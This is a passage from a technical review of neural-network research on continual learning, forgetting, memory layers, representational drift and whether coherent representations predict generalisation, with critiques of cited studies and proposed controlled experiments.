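In their 2022 study, Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed one component at a time in a small convolutional network. They tuned each version separately and averaged the results of five runs on the CIFAR-100 tasks.

| Version | Learning accuracy | Forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers | 76.4% | 8.7 | 68.1% |
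| Twice as wide | 77.5% | 8.0 | 69.9% |
| Twice as deep | 77.7% | 12.4 | 62.9% |
| With skip connections | 76.6% | 8.9 | 68.2% |
| With batch normalisation | 81.7% | 8.1 | 74.0% |
| With max pooling | 83.3% | 9.3 | 74.4% |
| With all three additions | 83.7% | 6.5 | 77.7% |

Skip connections, the image-network term for residual connections, made almost no difference. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area, mainly improved learning. But the versions with pooling also used more computation, because they applied their convolutions at more positions.

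Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean and spread over a batch of examples. At test time it uses running averages from training, which training on a new task can overwrite. These averages stayed stable on CIFAR-100, where batch normalisation helped. They changed a lot when each task shuffled the pixels of digit images differently, and batch normalisation increased forgetting there. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, avoids this problem because it keeps no running averages.

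Changing the input to the final classifier had a larger effect. ResNet-18, a standard residual network, averages each feature over the whole image before classifying it, which leaves the classifier with few inputs. Removing this step reduced forgetting from 36.8 to 11.2 points and barely changed learning accuracy. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. Averaging over smaller areas reduced ResNet-50's forgetting from about 18 points to 3.5, but it also lowered learning accuracy from 83.3% to 72.8%, and final average accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

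### Separate modules

Giving each task its own module and freezing that module after training prevents forgetting entirely. However, the network grows with every task and has to select the right module for each input, and old tasks can't benefit from later learning.

Hahn and Raghavan (2026), in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, change the size of one network instead. They argue that each task has a region of acceptable weights, and that a fixed architecture may leave too little overlap between these regions. In the one-weight example, if a loss of up to 0.5 is acceptable, w must be between 0.29 and 1.71 for task 1 and between 2.29 and 3.71 for task 2. No value of w suits both tasks, but adding a second weight that only task 2 uses would solve the problem.

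Hahn and Raghavan's method searches for a suitable number of units at each new task, then maps the old weights into the new shape. They report improvements of up to two orders of magnitude over fixed architectures. To show that changing the architecture matters, rather than just having more units, the method would also have to beat a fixed network that starts at the final size.

In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) study continual reinforcement learning and store about 256 varied policies (networks that choose actions) for each task. For a new or repeated task, they briefly train several stored policies and continue with the one that adapts best. Their agents learned more tasks and recovered old skills faster than agents with a single policy. The best policy for an old task was often not the best starting point for the next task, so storing only the best one would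 have lost useful alternatives. The method requires extra storage and search.

### Sparse experts and memory layers

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Experts that a token doesn't use receive no gradient from it, so sparse activation could reduce interference. But every token still updates the shared parts, such as attention, and different tasks may use the same experts.

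Memory layers take this idea further, with up to millions of very small experts. A memory layer replaces the fully connected part of a transformer block. For each token it does three things:

1. Compute a query vector.
2. Find the few stored keys that best match the query.
3. Output a weighted average of the values stored with those keys.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a 1.3-billion-parameter language model one such layer with a million slots. During fine-tuning, they updated only the values in slots that the new text used often and ordinary text used rarely. The score for a slot is

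(its share of accesses in the batch) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text and b is how many of them used the slot. With 1,000 such batches, a slot with 2% of the accesses that appears in 900 of them scores 0.002. One with 1% of the accesses that appears in only nine scores 0.046, so it has priority for the update.

Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using paraphrases of each. They then measured how much its score dropped on Natural Questions, a separate test of factual knowledge.

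| Method | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Update all weights | 89% |
| LoRA (freeze the weights and train small additions) | 71% |
| Sparse memory updates | 11% |

Sparse activation alone was not enough to limit forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that the new text used, the model learned about as much but forgot more. Choosing slots only by how often the new text used them also increased forgetting. Training therefore has to leave general-purpose slots unchanged.

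The comparison is imperfect because the memory model knew more at the start and its million slots of 1,024 numbers add about a billion stored values. It also used SGD, while the other methods used a version of Adam. Sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used Adam, so the optimiser does not explain the whole difference. Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, so it is unclear whether the method would protect skills such as programming.

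In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) took an already trained model with half a billion parameters and replaced the fully connected parts of three blocks with memory layers. They then trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage from the replacement. Updating only selected memory slots caused less forgetting than updating all the weights. But the fully updated model also learned little of the new material, so it was a weak baseline. The best rule for choosing slots differed between the two sets of questions.

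### Nested learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) protects knowledge by updating different parts of a network at different rates. Its continuum memory system replaces the fully connected part of a transformer block with a chain of smaller networks, each of which collects gradients for a set number of tokens before it changes. Over 4,096 tokens, networks that update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens change 256 times, 16 times and once, respectively. The fastest network adapts quickly, and the slowest may keep what the fastest has overwritten.

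Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models had to translate Manchu and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, into English after studying material on both. An ordinary model that relied on its context did well with one language at a time, but much worse when it studied them one after the other. With three extra memory levels, the new design almost matched the ordinary model's one-language results.

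This is encouraging, but two languages make a short sequence. Behrouz and colleagues also tested how much the memory system contributes to their full architecture, Hope. Removing it raised perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04, which shows that it helps with language modelling but not that it prevents forgetting. They do not consider forgetting solved, and argue that any network of limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more.

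### Can one design learn more and forget less?

Raising the learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, until training breaks down. A fair comparison should therefore test each design at many settings and plot its performance on new material against its retention of old material. One design is clearly better only if it can match the other's learning with less forgetting, or learn more with the same forgetting.

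Lin and colleagues made such a comparison, varying the learning rate, the size of the LoRA additions and the number of memory slots updated. Sparse memory updates gave the best combinations of learning and retention. Extra computation probably doesn't explain this result, because each token uses only a tiny part of the memory, while the layer it replaced used 50 million weights for every token. But the memory model stored far more parameters, so the comparison was not equal in storage.

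Batch normalisation also improved both learning and retention in the small CIFAR-100 network, with little extra computation. But it reduced forgetting by only 0.6 points, and it made results worse on the shuffled digits. None of these designs has yet improved both learning and retention across varied tasks with compute, memory and tuning held equal.

### When the code changes but the output does not

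Representational drift changes a network's internal code without changing its behaviour. Suppose a layer has two units without an activation function, and the output is a weighted sum of their activations. Rotating the activations and the output weights together by 90 degrees gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for a cat | 3, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Activations for a dog | 1, 2 | −2, 1 |
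| Output weights | 2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Output for the cat | 7 | 7 |
| Output for the dog | 4 | 4 |

If the output weights had stayed at 2 and 1, the outputs would have become 1 and −3, and the network would have forgotten the task.

Not every measure can detect this change:

| Measure | Does it detect the rotation? |
|---|---|
| Each unit's activations before and after | Yes |
| A probe trained before the rotation and reused after it | Yes |
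| A new probe, or stitching with a new linear map | No, because training can undo the rotation |
| Linear CKA or mutual k-nearest neighbours | No, because all distances stay the same |
| Shesha | Not here, but it can detect other rotations |

Comparing individual units makes sense here because each unit is the same unit at both times. Drift can also stretch some directions more than others, which may change CKA and neighbour scores.

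Drift can cause trouble when another part of the system relies on the old code. Lillo and Cheney use a separate network to place policies in a space where similar behaviours should be close together. If that network changes, the stored positions become out of date, and useful policies are harder to find even though the policies have not changed. Lillo and Cheney therefore keep reference examples to limit the drift and regularly recompute the positions.

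### What drift might do for continual learning

In animals' brains, neurons' responses to the same place or stimulus can also drift over days or weeks while behaviour stays stable. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues proposed in *Learning continually with representational drift* (December 2025) that this drift is a by-product of keeping old skills while staying able to learn. Connections between neurons are constantly lost and replaced, and new learning changes them further, so the brain has to keep adjusting to maintain old behaviour.

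They then considered which methods for artificial networks would allow drift:

| Method | Likely effect on drift |
|---|---|
| Freeze modules, or penalise changes to important weights | Prevents or limits it |
| Train on stored old examples (replay), or preserve old outputs | Allows it |
| Restrict updates to directions that don't affect old tasks | Allows it |
| Reset some weights or add noise | May cause it, if another method preserves old performance |

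In the FIRE paper, Han and colleagues proved a theorem that supports the first row. If the weights stay within a given size, a small total change in them limits how much a layer's table of similarities between inputs can change.

Replay allows drift because later layers can keep adjusting to changes in earlier ones. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore suggest combining replay with a method that preserves plasticity, such as resetting some weights. They expect performance to remain stable while representations drift, but have not tested this. They also see no obvious way for drift itself to improve retention.

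Evidence conflicts on whether learning new tasks speeds up drift. It did in a study of artificial networks, but in a study of mice, exposure to new environments slowed the drift of an older memory. The mouse study had no clear measure of performance, so it is unclear whether the animals' behaviour stayed stable.

To test whether drift is useful or only a by-product, researchers could train matched artificial networks with replay and weight resets, penalising half of them for changes in each unit's responses to old examples. If the penalised networks learned new tasks equally well, drift would probably be only a by-product. If they learned worse, drift might be useful, or the penalty might also have restricted other useful changes to the weights. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a control penalty that restricts the weights equally but lets the old representations rotate.

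## Testing whether coherence and stability predict generalisation

Researchers also need controls of this kind, which many studies lack, to find out whether coherent representations or stable training make a network generalise better.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across published models | A property and good performance tend to occur together | Size, data and training also differ |
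| Correlation within one architecture | The same, with fewer other differences | The networks may differ too little, and a common cause is still possible |
| Intervention on the representation | Changing the property changes generalisation | The intervention may change something else too |
| Proof | The link must hold under stated assumptions | Real networks may violate the assumptions |

*From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes two tests of the second kind from a benchmark called ReSi. Both compare networks that differ only in their random seed. The first correlates the similarity between two networks' representations with the difference in their accuracy. The second correlates that similarity with the difference in their outputs on each input, which is stricter because equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. ReSi uses these tests to evaluate similarity measures, but the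 same design would work for coherence.

An intervention is more convincing, but it needs a control. For example, the organisers that made representations more regular also sped up grokking, but perhaps partly by making optimisation easier. A proof is conclusive only if its assumptions hold and it is about the right property. The deep-lifts theorem guarantees that most weight settings that fit the data generalise well, but not that networks with those weights are coherent.

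### How two model families can create a correlation

Suppose someone measures coherence and test accuracy in six published models:

| | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 60%, 61%, 60% |
| Family B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 80%, 81%, 80% |

Across all six models, the correlation between coherence and accuracy is 0.88, and the best-fitting line rises by about 5 points of accuracy for every 0.1 of coherence, but within each family the correlation is exactly zero. If family B trained on ten times as much data as family A, the extra data could have raised both coherence and accuracy, and making a family A model more coherent might not make it more accurate.

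Comparing models within each family removes this problem only for causes that are constant within a family. If the larger models in a family are both more coherent and more accurate, size can still create a correlation between coherence and accuracy.

### Local dimension and ImageNet accuracy

The local intrinsic dimension of a representation is roughly the number of directions in which it varies within a small neighbourhood. To estimate it around one input, let T_j be the distance to the input's j-th nearest neighbour, and compute

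dimension = 1 / (average of ln(T_K / T_j) for j = 1 to K − 1)

With K = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is about 1. With distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 4.7. In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so an input's neighbours tend to be at similar distances. Real estimates use a larger K and average over many inputs.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, applied this to pretrained vision models. In the convolutional ConvNeXt family, models with lower local dimension were more accurate on ImageNet, which tests generalisation to new images of familiar categories. Their representations were also more similar to those of the most accurate model. The correlations were slightly weaker but still significant across 51 models from four families,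 including transformers.

These analyses used the same test images for every model, and the first also kept the broad architecture the same, but the models differed in size and training data. The logarithm of parameter count correlated at −0.76 with local dimension and 0.95 with accuracy. If size were the only link between dimension and accuracy, they would still correlate at about −0.76 × 0.95 = −0.72. A fairer test would compare models of the same size trained on the same data.

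The result also depends on the neighbourhood size K. With large neighbourhoods, the correlations weakened and sometimes changed sign. For the comparison across four families, Yu and colleagues used the values of K that had worked best for ConvNeXt, which may have made the link look stronger than it is.

Average local dimension did not differ systematically between the four families, so it is no basis for preferring one of them. It also doesn't measure coherence. The hidden activations of both the shared and the duplicated adding network vary in one direction around almost every input, so both networks have a local dimension of 1.

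### Compression bottlenecks

An older idea is that networks generalise by discarding information about the input that the task does not require. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews experiments that contradict a simple version of this idea. Networks with tanh activations compressed their inputs during training, while ReLU networks did not. Some networks generalised badly even though they compressed their inputs, and networks that did not compress them could differ widely in how well they generalised.

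In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tested compression by intervention. Their network had to predict the next step of a system with three variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz system. They hid the three variables by projecting them into ten dimensions at a random angle and adding noise. The network passed these inputs through 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights, then a trained linear layer (the bottleneck), then a linear readout.

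The experimenters trained the network on three systems, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three other systems that were not in the training data. The network predicted both well when it had the bottleneck. When the readout instead took its input directly from the 500 units, the network fitted the training data but failed both tests. The recurrent weights and the task were the same in both versions.

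This is good evidence that the trained layer helps, but not that its narrowness does. The prediction error was lowest when the layer had ten units, as many as the input, and rose only slightly when it was wider. A ten-unit layer also cannot limit what this network computes, because the network has ten outputs and any linear map from the 500 units to those outputs can pass through ten units without loss. The benefit must therefore come from how training set the weights. Training a 500-unit layer in the same way would test whether compression also helps.

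Rajpal and Goodman also measured causal emergence, Ψ. Ψ is the information that a three-dimensional summary of the bottleneck provides about its own next state, minus the sum of the information that each recurrent unit alone provides about that state. During training, Ψ fell and then rose, while prediction error fell steadily. After training, networks with a more predictable summary and less predictive individual units had lower error. These results are only correlational, and Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that generalisation may not require emergence.

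In their results, task difficulty confounded the relationship between error on new rotations and error on new systems. The correlation across all the trained networks was 0.34, but it fell to 0.03 when they controlled for task difficulty. Among networks on equally hard tasks, performance on new rotations therefore barely predicted performance on new systems.

### Factorised representations and new combinations

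A representation is linearly factorised if it is a sum of separate vectors, one for each concept. Suppose a network represents three kinds of photograph like this:

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Cat | (1, −1) | Absent from training |

A linear classifier trained on these three learns to output "cat" when the first number is positive. If the network represents a cat outdoors as (1, 1), the classifier correctly outputs "cat". This representation is factorised, because changing a dog to a cat always adds (2, 0) and moving the animal outdoors always adds (0, 2). If the network instead represents the cat outdoors as (−0.5, 1), the classifier outputs "dog".

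Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, successful generalisation requires this structure. Their theorem concerns k yes-or-no concepts and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. The training set can contain just over half of all combinations of the concepts, or only k + 1 of them: one starting combination and k others that each differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, the smaller set has 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

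The theorem then assumes that, whichever permitted training set the classifiers learned from, they are right on every combination and give the same probabilities. It follows that the representation is a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts moves it in directions at right angles.

The assumption of equal probabilities is very strong, and classifiers can answer correctly without exact factorisation. If the network represented the cat outdoors as (0.5, 1), the representation would not be factorised, but classifiers trained on any three of the four combinations would still get the fourth right, and only their probabilities would differ. Uselis and colleagues describe the equal-probability assumption as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice.

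This structure is closer to coherence than local dimension is. In the duplicated adding network, increasing the sum changes the first unit in physics and the second in calculus. The direction of the change therefore depends on the context, so the representation is not factorised.

Uselis and colleagues also found that published vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, were partly factorised, and that the more factorised models recognised unseen combinations better. This tests the right kind of generalisation, but the result is again a correlation across models that differ in other ways.

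A representation can also be well organised on familiar combinations but fail on new ones, as *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) notes from earlier experiments. The point (−0.5, 1) is an example, because the representation of the three training combinations has no flaws. Researchers therefore need to withhold some combinations when they train the classifier, and ideally when they train the network too.

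In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) built the factorisation into a network. The task is set in an artificial world where hidden variables interact, much as the season affects what you can infer from sunlight about the time of day. The network receives 30 noisy observations that depend on a few of these variables and has to infer the value of one of them.

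In the first experiment, the networks received the interactions as input. A fully trained recurrent network reached the best possible accuracy. A network with fixed recurrent weights did only as well as an observer who ignores the interactions, even when the two networks had the same number of trainable parameters. With a single variable, and so no interactions to use, the two networks were equally accurate.

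In the second experiment, the network had to learn the interactions. It learned a set of vectors for each variable and computed each pair's interaction from the dot products of their vectors. The 500 variables form 124,750 possible pairs, but the network needs only 500 sets of vectors. Schwarcz reserved 10% of the variables for testing. During training, these appeared only one at a time, beside an ordinary variable, and the network never had to infer their values. At test time, both variables came from the reserved group.

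The network handled these new pairs well when the world had 500 variables. With fewer, it learned the training variables but did not generalise to the new pairs. The architecture was the same throughout, so the factorised design also needed sufficiently varied data to generalise. The experiment covered only two interacting variables at a time, and the network's design matched how the artificial world worked, so it is unclear how much a similar design would help on natural data.

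### Equal error, different alignment

If good networks converge on similar representations, alignment between networks should indicate good generalisation. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* by Umar and Laio tests this with pairs of identical networks trained on separate noisy datasets from the same source. Alignment and error both depended on the amount of training data, and alignment was lowest near the point where the networks could just fit all their training examples.

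For two-layer linear networks with more training examples than inputs, they derived the correlation between the two networks' learned directions:

correlation = S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

Here S is the signal-to-noise ratio and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. With α = 3, the correlation is 0.67 when S = 1 and 0.91 when S = 5. The error on new examples is the same in both cases, so Umar and Laio conclude that networks with equal error can differ in alignment.

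That conclusion depends on measuring error in absolute terms. If the noise has variance 1, the average squared distance from the true answer is about 0.5 in both cases. But the signal's variance is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the error is about 50% of the signal's variance in the first and 10% in the second. In this setting, the correlation is exactly 1 / (1 + relative error), so higher alignment always means better generalisation if error is measured relative to the signal.

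Their other finding, which is harder to explain away, is that a network with a more informative representation can have higher error. They trained a linear network and a ReLU network with the same number of units on the same data, whose true rule was linear. The linear network had lower error at almost every dataset size, but close neighbours in the ReLU network's representation predicted close neighbours in the linear network's representation better than the reverse. The ReLU network's representation was more informative in this sense, probably because the linear network kept little more than the one direction it needed for the answer. Preserving more information can make a representation useful for other tasks without improving performance on the current one.

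### Alignment with vision models and benchmark scores

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model on 1,024 images and their captions. They measured alignment by mutual k-nearest neighbours with k = 10, and correlated it with accuracy on three benchmarks. The language models differed in architecture, size and training data, but the vision model, images and captions stayed the same.

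| Benchmark | Captions | Correlation with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | Detailed, written by people | 0.73 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | Detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| MMLU | The same, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |
| MMLU | Noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| MMLU | Short, written by a model | 0.26 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Detailed, written by people | Not significant |

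Calibration did not change the correlations for ARC and for MMLU with the detailed captions. Herbst and colleagues suggest that ARC and MMLU require knowledge of the world that images also contain, while GSM8K mainly requires mathematical reasoning. This is plausible, but 21 models are too few to establish the contrast. The 95% confidence interval for the ARC correlation is about 0.44 to 0.88, and a GSM8K correlation of up to 0.43 would also have been non-significant. Models from the same family are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

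These benchmarks test performance on new questions, but the 21 models' training data differ so much that nobody can say how new each question was to each model, so the results are weak evidence about generalisation to new combinations or tasks. They do show that alignment with vision models is a poor general measure of a language model's ability.

### Similar geometry, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Across the same 14 models, the average CKA was 0.897 on problems that few models solved and 0.830 on problems that most solved. Pairs of models also had higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers than on problems where they agreed.

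The most surprising result was that the 14 architectures had more similar representations with random weights (average CKA 0.864) than after training (0.612). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from shared architecture rather than learning.

Chance similarity could explain much of this, because the scores come from ordinary CKA without debiasing or calibration. Unrelated layers of 3,000 units with independent Gaussian activations would score about 0.79 on 800 problems and 0.94 on 200. Training usually lowers the chance level, so a fall from 0.864 to 0.612 need not mean that the models became less alike. The number of problems in each group also affects the score, which weakens the comparison between hard and easy problems. The gap between them was also inconsistent across subjects. On hard problems, CKA was higher by 0.110 in science, 0.084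 in truthfulness and only 0.007 in common sense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics.

The neighbour scores are some evidence that the untrained result is not due to chance alone. With k = 5, the overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Similar prompts probably explain part of the overlap.

But this result may not hold for other models or texts. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two small models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, before and after training:

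| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training made the two models far less alike when measured by CKA, but more alike when measured by neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the fall in CKA to a few very large activations in the trained models. Although this is only one pair of models, it shows that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion.

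Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answer would be right. It was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, which they take as a sign that the shared information has little effect on reasoning. However, the activations that predict whether an answer will be right may not be the ones that produce it. For example, a model could represent a question as difficult without using that to choose an answer.

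The study is good evidence that models with similar geometry can give different answers, but it does not show how the models reasoned. Because it compares models with each other, it also can't establish whether a more coherent model would generalise better.

### Smoother training and less drift

Comparing SimpleHC and mHC, two designs for multiple residual streams, comes close to directly testing whether smoother training helps when loss is equal. SimpleHC's gradients fluctuated much less than mHC's, but the two designs had almost the same loss and benchmark scores, so smoother training brought no clear advantage. However, the designs also differ in other ways, and the gradient measurements come from smaller models than the benchmark scores.

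A better test would use a single architecture. Researchers could disturb half of the training runs at random times, for example by multiplying the learning rate by ten for a few steps, and then train every run to the same training loss. The disturbed runs would probably need more steps to reach it, so some undisturbed runs should continue for the same number of steps. If the undisturbed networks did better on new examples or combinations, smooth training would have helped generalisation in that setting.

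Drift, by definition, does not change a network's behaviour on the tested inputs, so reducing it cannot improve accuracy on those inputs. Reducing it could still affect behaviour on other inputs or later learning. Researchers could test this by continuing to train networks that already fit the data, penalising changes in activations in half of the networks, and comparing the two groups' accuracy on withheld combinations at equal training loss.

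### An experiment for the whole chain

To test whether an architecture generalises better because it is more coherent, researchers have to change the architecture and the coherence separately. A small task with known parts would make this possible:

1. Choose ten operations and ten contexts, which give 100 combinations. Train on 60 of them, making sure that every operation and every context appears several times. Use 20 others for tuning and keep the last 20 for the final test.
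2. Train two architectures, A and B, with separate tuning and several random seeds. Match them once on parameters and once on compute, and compare them at the same training loss.
3. Measure coherence on the training combinations only, by disrupting an operation in one context and testing it in another.
4. Train more copies of B with a penalty that encourages reuse, and others with a control penalty that restricts the activations equally in random directions.
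5. Train more copies of A with a penalty that discourages reuse.
6. Test every network on new examples of the training combinations, on the withheld combinations, and on how quickly it learns an eleventh operation.

The penalty in step 4 could be based on linear factorisation. For two operations o and p in two contexts c and d, it is

‖[z(o, c) − z(p, c)] − [z(o, d) − z(p, d)]‖²

where z is the average activation vector for a combination. The penalty is zero if replacing one operation with the other changes the representation in the same way in both contexts. As with the organisers, the activations need rescaling first. Step 3 is still necessary for these copies, because a regular geometry does not prove that the network reuses a mechanism.

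Suppose the networks then have these accuracies on the withheld combinations:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 90% |
| B | 70% |
| B with the control penalty | 73% |
| B with the reuse penalty | 85% |

The reuse penalty adds 12 points more than the control, which is 60% of the 20-point gap between the architectures. If discouraging reuse in A also lowers its accuracy without changing its training loss, the two results together would be strong evidence that coherence causes much of A's advantage on this task. If the reuse penalty makes B as coherent as A but no more accurate than the control, A's advantage must have another cause, such as easier optimisation.

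The number of seeds needed depends on how much accuracy varies between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points when the standard deviation is σ points, each version needs about 16σ²/δ² runs. If δ and σ are both 5 points, that is 16 runs, which is practical for small networks. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a second optimiser, because networks trained with Muon and SGD can differ in whether they learn a shared mechanism.
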